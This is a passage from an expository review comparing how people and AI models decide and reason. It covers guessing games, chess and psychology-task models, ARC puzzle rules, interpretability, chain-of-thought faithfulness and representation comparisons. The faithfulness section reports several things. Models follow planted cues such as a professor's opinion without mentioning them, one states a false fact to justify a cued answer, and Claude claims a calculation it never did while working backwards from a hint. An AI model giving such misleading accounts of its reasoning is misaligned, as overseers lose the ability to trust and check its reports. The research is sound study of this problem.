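All five models played closer to the equilibrium than people did. But the number of steps fitted to each model changes with the fraction. GPT-4o guessed a little over 20 in both versions, whereas a player who always thinks two steps ahead would change its guess between them. The formula therefore describes each average guess but doesn't show that any model reasons in a fixed number of steps.

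Playing closer to theory is also different from playing well. A press release from the authors' university, HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, attributes the models' frequent losses to playing "too smart". With a fraction of two-thirds and students averaging 36.7, the winning number is about 24, so GPT-4o's guess of 22 was good and Llama's 2.8 was poor. With a fraction of one-half, the winning number is about 13.5, so Claude Sonnet was almost exactly right and GPT-4o guessed too high. That explanation therefore fits some models in some versions of the game. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents, so a guess may partly reflect how the model played that role.

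With only two players, reasoning about the opponent is unnecessary. If the numbers are a and b, two-thirds of their average is (a + b)/3, which is always closer to the smaller number, so choosing 0 never loses. Game theorists call this a *weakly dominant* strategy. Alekseenko and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the 500 explanations that the language models wrote in two-player games, and it found none that identified this strategy. On average, the models guessed between 19 and 26 against economics students. Llama's average was below 1 against an audience of conference-goers, so it must usually have chosen 0, but without giving this reason. People missed the strategy too. In the original experiments, the students averaged 35.6, and even people at conferences on decision-making averaged 21.7.

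*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) found the opposite, that language models reason zero to one steps ahead, fewer than people usually do. The choice of models could explain some of the disagreement. When Alekseenko and colleagues compared Llama models of different sizes in the two-thirds game, the average guess fell from 53 for the smallest to 18 for the largest. Generalizing about whether language models reason more or less deeply than people in this game would therefore be unwise.

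### Predicting people with a network

All these comparisons use equations that a researcher thought of in advance. The reverse method first trains a neural network to predict what people will do, without using a theory of how they decide. When another model's predictions differ from the network's, the difference can reveal something that model lacks.

Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, trained a neural network on a bandit task that 965 people had played for 150 rounds. Given a player's last four choices and rewards, the network predicted the next choice correctly 72.3 per cent of the time. A standard decision model, in which players learn the value of each option from its rewards, was correct 68.2 per cent of the time, and a second network given only the past choices was correct 69.9 per cent of the time. Some of what people do in such tasks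 therefore seems to be habit or pattern, such as trying the options in turn. The first network's advantage was greatest when no option was clearly best. However, the decision model was deliberately simple and had no term for repeating a choice, and the players earned no bonus for doing well, which may have made them less attentive to rewards.

The method is most useful when the situations are too varied to study one by one. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) draws on 10.9 million games of four-in-a-row that people had played on a phone app. The game is a relative of tic-tac-toe, played on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers already had a good decision model of how people plan in this game. It scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row, looks ahead along the most promising lines, discards moves that look poor, and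 sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do.

This planning model put a different move first in 2.7 million of the test positions. Most positions after the opening had occurred only once, so nobody could tell from the data whether a surprising move was typical or a slip. The network could help because it had learned from similar positions. It predicted 41.7 per cent of people's moves, compared with 34.9 per cent for the planning model, and making it larger no longer improved its predictions much. Kuperwajs and colleagues treated its performance as an estimate of how predictable people are, and attributed most of the remaining error to human randomness.

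For each position, they measured the gap between the two sets of predictions by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to move i and qᵢ is the planning model's probability for it. The sum is zero if the two agree, and large if the network is confident of a move that the planning model thinks unlikely. The researchers then looked through the positions with the largest gaps for common features.

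The researchers found that people often open in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. More importantly, the planning model often failed to block an opponent who was about to win, while people usually blocked. The network helped locate such errors, but the researchers had to work out the causes themselves. In this case, the planning model discarded the blocking move because it rated an attacking move elsewhere more highly, so its search never went deep enough to reach the loss. Giving extra weight to immediate threats corrected this. The largest gaps also suggested that people value rows of three that have no room for a fourth piece, but adding this to the planning model did not improve its predictions further. The improved planning model closed only about a tenth of the original gap in predictive accuracy, as measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to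 people's moves.

### Maia and the chess engines

In chess, the same approach can compare people with machines that play far better than they do. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young, Siddhartha Sen, Jon Kleinberg and Ashton Anderson introduced Maia, a set of neural networks similar in design to those in the strongest chess programs. They trained the networks to predict the move a person would make instead of the move most likely to win. Each network learned from millions of online games between players of about the same rating, with levels across the networks ranging from near-beginner to good amateur. At their best, the networks predicted about half of all moves, more than conventional engines did, and each was most accurate for players near the level it had learned from.

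A researcher can give Maia and an engine the same position and compare Maia's predicted move with the engine's choice. If the engine rates one move well above the others and Maia predicts a different one, people and the engine tend to choose differently in that position. The comparison works even for positions nobody has reached before, which matters because most chess positions after the opening are new.

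People may also differ from an engine merely because they are weaker, and Maia's rating levels help identify such cases. Suppose an engine prefers a quiet pawn move. If the predicted probability of this move rises from 5 per cent for weak players to 60 per cent for strong ones, people probably learn to find it as they improve. If it stays at 5 per cent at every level, the position is a better candidate for a real difference in strategy. Grandmasters, whom the original networks do not cover, might still find the move.

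The developers and their colleagues have since adapted Maia to individual players by training it further on their games. Maia-2, from 2024, replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input, which makes its predictions for neighbouring levels more consistent. Other chess networks also predict how long a person will think. Maia can be a good benchmark for what people do even if it works quite differently inside, and none of this work shows that it chooses moves by a human procedure.

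### Is Centaur like a person?

Centaur extends this approach to psychology experiments in general. It is a Llama language model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that people made in over 160 experiments. It often predicts people's choices better than decision models designed for particular tasks. Two studies in which Centaur made its own choices reached different conclusions about how human its behaviour is.

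Rmus and colleagues compared Centaur with their three AI agents on the deck, card-sorting and tile tasks. Centaur differed from people by an average Cohen's *d* of 0.44, while the agents differed by 1.07 to 1.65. A classifier mistook 44 per cent of Centaur's runs for human ones, but at most 20 per cent of the other models' runs.

In the four-button task, however, Guiomar and colleagues found that Centaur did little better than guessing, and no better than comparable Llama models that had not been trained on human choices. Its fitted parameters were far from people's, with low sharpness and high forgetting. In the potion game described earlier, Centaur also switched goals more often than people and did poorly on the final test.

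The two studies measured different things. Rmus and colleagues used features such as how often a player repeats a choice after a win. A player could match people on several of these without drawing sensible conclusions from the evidence. Success in the four-button task, by contrast, requires combining up to 15 observations. Centaur was closer to people than the models Rmus and colleagues compared it with, but this was easier to achieve because those models had not been trained to imitate people. The classifier still identified more than half of Centaur's runs as a machine's.

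Familiarity may also matter. The three tasks in the first study are standard in psychology or close to standard ones, and Centaur may have learned from similar experiments. The four-button task was new. Other results from Rmus and colleagues fit this explanation. Models they trained on people's choices in the same three tasks came about as close to people as Centaur did, with a distance of 0.40. When they tested such models on a task left out of training, the distance rose to 0.62.

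Finally, predicting a person's next choice is easier than playing like a person from start to finish. A model predicting the next choice sees what the person did before it. When the model plays by itself, it builds on its own earlier choices, so small departures from human behaviour can accumulate. Centaur could therefore play unlike a person even though it predicts people's choices well. The evidence so far supports using it to predict choices in familiar kinds of experiment, but not using it in place of people in new ones.

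### What the parameters can mean

Any decision model will return parameter values when fitted to a player's choices, even if the player decides in a completely different way from the model. Zhang and colleagues showed this by fitting their bandit equations to three standard computer algorithms. All three appeared to perseverate, although none contains a rule for repeating a choice. They kept choosing the option with the best estimate until new results changed that estimate. A high perseveration value in a person or a language model could have a similar cause, so it does not establish a habit of repeating choices.

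Combining different players can produce equally misleading values. Suppose half of a group always names the most probable button and the other half guesses. After one red from A, the group names A 62.5 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a sharpness of about 2.7, although nobody in the group has that sharpness. Guiomar and colleagues fitted their 46 participants as a single player, so the human values may not describe a typical person. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating values for individuals as well as the group.

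One parameter can also mask the effect of another. In the four-button task, the decision model multiplies a player's memory of the evidence by sharpness. If sharpness is close to zero, so is the product, and forgetful and stubborn players make the same nearly random choices. Guiomar and colleagues warn that memory is hard to estimate for players with such low sharpness. Centaur is one of them, so we can draw conclusions from its low sharpness but not from its apparent forgetfulness.

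Researchers check for such trade-offs by *parameter recovery*. They simulate players with known parameter values, fit the decision model to the simulated choices, and see whether the fit recovers the original values. Zhang and colleagues accurately recovered the values for simulated players resembling people. This shows that the fitting works if players follow the model's equations, but real players may not.

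A decision model may predict a player's choices well without capturing the procedure behind them. In one 15-round game of the four-button task played by gpt-oss-20b, button A showed three reds and one green, C showed five reds and two greens, and the other two buttons each showed one red and one green. With low reasoning, gpt-oss-20b mentioned only the first two reds from C and answered C, which fits the stubborn memory that Guiomar and colleagues had estimated for it. With extended reasoning, it answered A, as does Bayes' rule, which gives A a probability of about 44 per cent and C about 29 per cent.

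But the model's written reasoning compares the share of reds, 75 per cent for A and 71 per cent for C, instead of using Bayes' rule. Both methods give the same answer in this game, so the fitted parameters can't be used to tell which one the model used. The methods would give different answers if one button had shown red on its only press and another had shown nine reds and one green. The first button would have the higher share of reds, but the second would be about 22 times as probable under Bayes' rule.

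## Stated reasons and internal mechanisms

In the four-button game, gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning compared shares of reds, and its answer fitted both that method and Bayes' rule. Neither fact shows which computation inside the network produced the answer. When a decision maker gives a reason, three things can differ: the rule it states, the rule its answers fit, and the mechanism that produced the answers. For example, a doctor might say she diagnoses a disease from a shadow on the X-ray, while her diagnoses follow the patient's age more closely than the shadow. Her records would reveal that mismatch, but not what happened in her brain.

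### Stating the rule of a grid puzzle

In ARC puzzles, the solver has to work out the rule that changes one grid into another from a few examples. Researchers usually score only the final grid, but Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, also examined the rules solvers gave. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

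Three reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, tried each puzzle once and returned the finished grid and a rule in ordinary language. They received the grids either as images or as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. The human answers came from a 2023 study in which online participants saw the puzzles as images.

The researchers sorted the rules into three groups. An *intended* rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An *unintended* rule works on all the examples but relies on something else, and an *incorrect* rule fails on the examples. When four raters independently classified 192 of the rules, pairs of raters agreed on 85 per cent of them on average. The table covers models that could also run Python programs. Its last four columns give percentages of each solver's correct grids.

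| | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (images) | 73% | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |
| o3 (digits) | 75.6% | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (digits) | 60.4% | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (digits) | 55.0% | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| o3 (images) | 29.2% | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 0 |

With digits, o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people. But about 27 per cent of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's.

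Accuracy also varied with the type of rule. The published percentages imply that o3 stated an intended rule for 275 of the 480 puzzles with digits and got 264 (96 per cent) of those grids right. It stated an unintended rule for 137 puzzles and got 76 (55 per cent) right.

With images, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but solved 29.2 per cent. The gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stated the rule on 23.5 per cent and solved 5.8 per cent. The models often misread the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Scores based on grids alone therefore understated the models' ability at abstraction when the input was images, and overstated it when the input was digits.

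### The second-smallest colour

In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured squares and the answer is the colour in the middle. A human participant gave that rule. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by their digits from smallest to largest, and return the second, or the only one if there is just one.

If the row is 3, 5, 8, the middle colour is 5. Each digit appears once, so Claude Sonnet 4's rule returns the second smallest, which is also 5. If the row is 2, 2, 6, 2, 2, the rule returns the least common colour, 6, which is again in the middle. But if the row is 5, 3, 8, the middle colour is 3 and the rule still returns 5. The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so ranking them is a shortcut that works only when the labels happen to be in the right order. They were in this puzzle, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the correct grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro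 stated a very similar rule and was also correct.

Other unintended rules were closer to the designers' idea. In a puzzle about finding the bottom shape in an overlapping stack, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Partly covered shapes tend to have pieces missing, so the rule worked on the examples, but it would fail for a shape that was sparse to begin with. A few rules just described each example separately.

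In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&", so that any rule based on numerical order would no longer work. GPT-5.2 solved 77 and 81 per cent of the puzzles in two runs with digits, and 63 and 67 per cent with symbols. Some of its success with digits may therefore have depended on numerical patterns. The symbols may also have been harder because the model had trained on ARC puzzles that used digits.

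### Missing rules and unequal inputs

The comparison with people is limited because people saw images while the models saw digits, and people given digits might notice numerical patterns too. The difference in input may not explain everything, because 30 per cent of o3's correct answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule when it was given images. But the models often used image-processing programs to read the pictures and still had to write their answers in digits, so this is not a clean test.

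The human data are also incomplete. The 2023 study collected no rules for puzzles that people got wrong, and the raters could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules for puzzles that people solved. Excluding the unclassified rules raises people's share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7 to 9 per cent. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's 27 per cent. That is very unlikely, but the true difference between people and o3 could be much smaller than 20 percentage points.

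A single stated rule is also weak evidence that a model has a settled strategy. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model gave the same type of rule in all three runs for only about 55 per cent of the puzzles.

All three models are now out of date. Beger and colleagues did not examine the stated rules of newer models, so these percentages may not hold for current ones.

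Beger and colleagues also checked whether each model's grid followed from the rule it had stated, and it did in more than 90 per cent of cases. This shows that the rule and the answer usually agree, but not that the model used the rule to produce the answer, because it could have reached the answer in some other way and then written a rule to fit.

### Adding 36 and 59

A language model has done something similar with simple arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some activated others.

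The researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer at about 92. The other worked out the last digit from a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it got this answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

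Both methods give 95, so the correct answer doesn't show which one was used. A wrong answer might not show it either, because forgetting to carry the 1 and estimating too low could both produce 85. Only the internal evidence showed that the explanation was wrong.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to add without such guidance. Its explanation could therefore differ from its calculation without any deception, since training may not have connected the two.

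Anthropic says the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. The evidence that Claude used the parallel paths is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did no carrying at all.

The same method has also confirmed an explanation in one case. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its steps, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation. Given a hint that the final answer was 4, Claude worked backwards. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that it gave the cosine as 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

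### People's own explanations

People's reports about themselves are not a reliable standard either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

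Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices, so they give a reason that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would. This resembles Anthropic's account of the addition case, in which the model's explanation came from what people usually say about addition. Self-reports can still be accurate, since a person who has just carried a 1 on paper can usually say so, and a plausible reason is often the right one.

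This doubt also applies to the human rules for the grid puzzles. A participant who wrote "take the middle colour" may have seen the answer at once and put the rule into words afterwards. The 7 per cent figure for people, like the 27 per cent for o3, is based on the rules solvers stated.

### Do reasoning models mention a hint?

Claude explained its addition after it had answered. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use what it has written. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the answer. One way to test this is to plant a known influence and see whether the model mentions it.

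Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a cue added, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If a model changed its answer to B, another language model judged whether the chain of thought gave the cue as a reason for the change rather than merely repeating it.

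One question asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a cue, the model correctly chose "Mississippian". When the professor favoured "Hohokam", one response noted that Mississippian seemed the best fit but deferred to the professor. Another falsely stated that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds and did not mention the professor. The table shows how often models acknowledged each cue when it had changed their answer.

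| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", hardly any model acknowledged it. Reasoning models mentioned cues clearly more often than ordinary models did, but they still left out most types of cue more than half the time. A few of these omissions may not have been misleading, because some of the changed answers probably had nothing to do with the cue. Models changed their answers on 1 to 5 per cent of questions even without a meaningful cue, compared with 10 to 30 per cent with one.

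Chua and Evans suggest that training may explain the difference between the two kinds of model. DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers, while developers of ordinary models often reward the whole response, including the reasoning, for pleasing a reader. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o rate responses as such a reward system might, it gave higher ratings to the ones that did not mention the cue.

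Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge the influence of a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

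These percentages depend partly on who or what classifies the responses. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was almost no better than chance (κ = 0.06). Small differences in these percentages are therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

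Young also searched for words that referred to the hints, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. That seems too strong, because a final answer usually leaves out most of the reasoning, and a model can mention a hint without recognising its influence.

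### Leaving something out

An explanation can be incomplete without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that any short text has to omit most of a network's computation, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. Many of the chains of thought that the hint test had flagged passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them for some models. When allowed to generate more text, models mentioned hints up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings.

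Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint could influence a model's answer through its chain of thought without being mentioned there. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write that the Hohokam built mounds, which might then lead it to answer "Hohokam". That statement would be a real cause of the answer, but the chain of thought would mislead readers about the whole process because it would not show why the model wrote the statement.

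Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. The third side is 13, so the perimeter is 30. If a planted note says the perimeter is 32 and the model answers 32 without mentioning the note, the text leaves out the real cause. If the model writes that the third side is 16 but then adds 13 and still gets 30, it must have corrected the mistake outside the text.

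Soundness is the least convincing condition, because a model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately has given a faithful explanation. Barez and colleagues accept that a model's reasoning can be incorrect, but they list soundness among the jointly necessary conditions.

They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought, dating from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7 per cent of them, the method or a claim about safety depended on the chain of thought showing how the model actually reached its answers. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

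### Is the text thinking?

Researchers largely agree that language models answer more accurately when they generate text first, but disagree about whether the meaning of that text causes the improvement. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that the text may help the model without being a reliable record of reasoning.

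Their main evidence comes from networks they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps a standard search program took to solve it, and the correct path. Unlike ordinary English, such a record can be checked line by line. Even networks trained on correct records often wrote an invalid record followed by a correct path, and whether the record was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct.

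They then trained other networks with swapped records, pairing each maze with the record from a different maze. These networks were about as accurate as those with correct records. Accuracy fell only when the training set mixed correct and swapped records, which suggests that a consistent pattern mattered more than the records' content.

The swapped records show that meaningless text can help a network, but they don't show that other networks ignore the meaning of what they write. A person might mutter nonsense to remember a name and still read each line of working when doing long division. The loose relation between valid records and correct paths is more direct evidence that networks ignore meaning, though it comes from networks trained on one kind of puzzle.

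Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of open models in which between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps in a chain of thought had almost no effect on the answers to mathematics questions. It also quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who replied to sceptics that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and pointed to the published chain of thought behind an OpenAI model's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. The published text was a rewritten summary that two people had produced with the help of another model. The leading American AI companies don't publish raw chains of thought, so outsiders cannot check them.

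The sceptics Quanta Magazine interviewed did not deny that the models solve hard problems, and they accepted that findings about smaller open models may not apply to the best current ones. A correct proof is convincing however it was produced, but for comparing strategies, a readable chain of thought is best treated as a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test it by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Young describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or added mistakes. The effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task, so a chain of thought may be a better guide to how a model solves some kinds of problem than others.

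### Comparing representations

Researchers can also compare how two systems encode the same inputs, without relying on stated reasons. When a network processes an input, each unit in a layer takes on a number. The list of these numbers is the input's *representation* in that layer. The units in one network don't correspond to those in another network or in a brain, so comparing their lists number by number would be meaningless.

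One solution is to take a set of inputs, calculate the distance between every pair of their representations within each system, and correlate the two sets of distances. If cats are close to dogs and far from cars in both systems, the correlation will be high. Another is to look for weighted sums that convert one system's numbers into the other's.

These methods can disagree. Suppose two systems each use two numbers to encode four objects: a small red one, a small blue one, a large red one and a large blue one. In system A, the number for size is 0 or 10 and the number for colour is 0 or 1. In system B, size is 0 or 1 and colour is 0 or 10. Dividing A's size by ten and multiplying its colour by ten gives B exactly, so the conversion method finds perfect agreement. But A puts objects of the same size close together, while B puts objects of the same colour close together, so the correlation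 between their distances is about −0.49. Both results are right, because the systems contain the same information but represent different objects as similar.

Which representations are most similar also depends on how distance is defined. For example, the straight-line distance from (1, 0) is 2 units to (3, 0) and 1 unit to (1, 1), so (1, 1) is closer. *Cosine distance* compares only direction, so the cosine distance from (1, 0) to (3, 0) is zero and (1, 1) is farther away. A claim that a network represents things as people do is therefore incomplete without the distance measure, the layer and the set of inputs.

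### Puzzles grouped by operation

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used distances to see which grid puzzles a network treats as alike. They wrote a program that builds each puzzle from a grid layout, a way of selecting objects, and an action to perform on them. For example, it might place dots around a hollow rectangle, select the objects inside the rectangle, and colour them green. They used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 original concepts.

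They recorded a network's activity just after it read the three examples in a puzzle, and averaged it over eight different sets of examples. They calculated how often a puzzle's average activity was closer to that of another puzzle with the same label than to that of one with a different label. Chance is 50 per cent. The table shows the results for one layer of Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model they tested, and for VARC, a much smaller network that they trained on the new puzzles.

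| Puzzles share | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Designers' concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Way of selecting objects | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Both networks grouped puzzles mainly by action, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, rather than by a concept such as "inside and outside". In Qwen3.5-27B, the early layers grouped puzzles more by layout, and action became more important in later layers. Puzzles with the same action might look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues repeated the analysis using only visually similar puzzles. The figure for action fell only slightly, from 73.4 to 71.6 per cent.

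This doesn't show that the networks differ from people. Mondorf and colleagues did not measure how people group the puzzles, and people might also put "colour the things inside green" closer to "colour the things above green" than to "remove the things inside". The designers' concepts record what they meant to test, not how people group the puzzles. The two sets of labels also overlap, because half of the concepts, such as copying and counting, are themselves operations.

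Models with orderly representations could still answer unreliably. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and Qwen3.5-27B got at least one right for 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten right for only 23 per cent. VARC got all ten right for 2 per cent of the puzzles when it was given three examples of each, and for 58 per cent when it was given 24. Three examples may often have been too few for VARC to learn a rule that worked on every grid.

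### Changing the mechanism

Mondorf and colleagues state that the link they found between representations and behaviour is only a correlation. A network may encode the operation a puzzle requires without using that information to produce its answer. To test whether it uses the information, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes. Pfungst did something similar when he used deliberate head movements to make Hans stop tapping.

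Anthropic's researchers tested how Claude answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude could have memorised "Austin" as the answer to the whole question, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced Claude's internal features for Texas with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised answer should not have changed, so the experiment is good evidence that Claude used the state as an intermediate step.

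Using the same technique, the researchers found that Claude can choose a rhyme before it begins a line. They had expected it to do so only when it reached the end. After a line ending in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" before Claude had begun the next line. When they removed these features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted features for "green", it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green".

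Interventions can still give misleading results. If removing a feature changes nothing, another part of the network may have taken over its function. A very large intervention may put the network into a state that no ordinary input would cause. Even a successful intervention shows only that the feature matters for the prompts tested.

For the grid puzzles, Mondorf and colleagues propose shifting a puzzle's representation towards the group for another operation. If the network then removed an object it would otherwise have recoloured, this would show that the grouping helps to produce the answer. Researchers can rarely make such precise changes in a human brain, so even when they have traced a network's mechanism in detail, they usually have to compare it with a human strategy inferred from answers, response times and people's own reports.

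## Performance, competence and fair comparison

People and machines seldom take a test under quite the same conditions. They may get different instructions, see different versions of the input or have a different number of attempts, and any of these can produce a gap that looks like a difference in strategy.

### What a system knows and what it does

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied a distinction from linguistics and infant research to this problem. *Competence* is a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain what it can do. *Performance* is how it behaves when a situation calls for that knowledge. Few English speakers can follow "The cat the dog the boy fed chased ran away" at first hearing, although they know all the grammar it requires and can work out on paper that the boy fed the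 dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat ran away. They fail because they can't hold that many unfinished clauses in memory. An English speaker who fails to follow a sentence in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

Babies can fail at a task despite having the underlying ability. They drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air, the babies looked longer at the floating ones. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. Looking longer may not be enough to establish knowledge, but the babies evidently had an expectation that their handling of toys had not revealed.

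Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, which might only mean they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but far fewer than a child with similar experience, and never mastered the grammar.

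Success without ability is just as common. A tourist who has memorised one Mandarin sentence may pronounce it perfectly without being able to form another. Hans tapped out the correct answers to sums without being able to do arithmetic, and a language model solved the middle-colour puzzle by ranking arbitrary digits.

The distinction between competence and performance can be abused, because someone can blame any failure on some obstacle to performance. In both animal examples, the researchers avoided this by naming a particular obstacle, finding a test without it, and accepting the result either way. Anyone who says that a language model "really" understands a task it keeps failing should be able to do the same.

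### Unequal conditions

A person and a network receive somewhat different input from the same photograph. Human vision is sharp and colourful at the centre of gaze but blurred and nearly colour-blind towards the edge, while a digital image can be equally sharp all over. This difference can matter, since blurring a network's input made its errors noticeably more like people's in an experiment described earlier.

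People and machines can also have different response options. Image networks usually have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so a network given a pattern that people see as meaningless noise might label it an armadillo. A person would say that it isn't a picture of anything, but the network can't. Firestone describes experiments in which people saw such images along with some of the network's labels, and picked the network's answer more often than chance. Part of the original difference therefore came from the available answers. But people may just be good at guessing what a machine would call the image, so the result doesn't show that they see an armadillo in the noise.

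The number of attempts allowed can change a score substantially. If a solver has a 60 per cent chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of solving it within three is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who fails a puzzle once will often fail it again, but a human score over three attempts is still not comparable with a model's score on one.

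Practice and instructions are easy to overlook because psychologists provide them routinely. Suppose people and a language model have to decide whether the verb in a deeply nested sentence should be singular or plural. The people first practice on some sentences and learn which answers were right, while the model gets only the question. If the model does worse, it may lack the grammar, or it may have misunderstood the task. Adding a few worked examples to its prompt would help distinguish these explanations, as would testing people who have had no practice.

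*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people tire over repeated trials, while an algorithm can be put through the same trials many times without tiring. It also notes that a program trained to spot pedestrians has only the skills its training gave it, while drivers looking for pedestrians can't set aside everything else they know about streets.

Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer: to give the machine human limits, to give people the machine's limits, or to give each a version of the task that suits it. The third is the least obvious because people and machines no longer do exactly the same task.

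### The smallest recognisable piece

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined a comparison that was flawed because it used identical images for people and machines. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs or reduced their resolution, step by step, until most people could no longer name the object. The share of people who could name it fell sharply between the last two versions of each photograph. Computer vision programs showed a much smaller drop on the same pairs of images, which suggested that people rely on features that the programs don't use.

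But the researchers had chosen those pairs by finding the point at which *human* recognition fails, and a program's recognition might fail just as sharply at a different point. When Funke and colleagues searched for the smallest pieces that a neural network could recognise, its recognition also dropped sharply at the next step down. The size of the drop was therefore no longer evidence that people and the network differ. They might still need different pieces of a photograph, which would be a better reason to think that they use different features.

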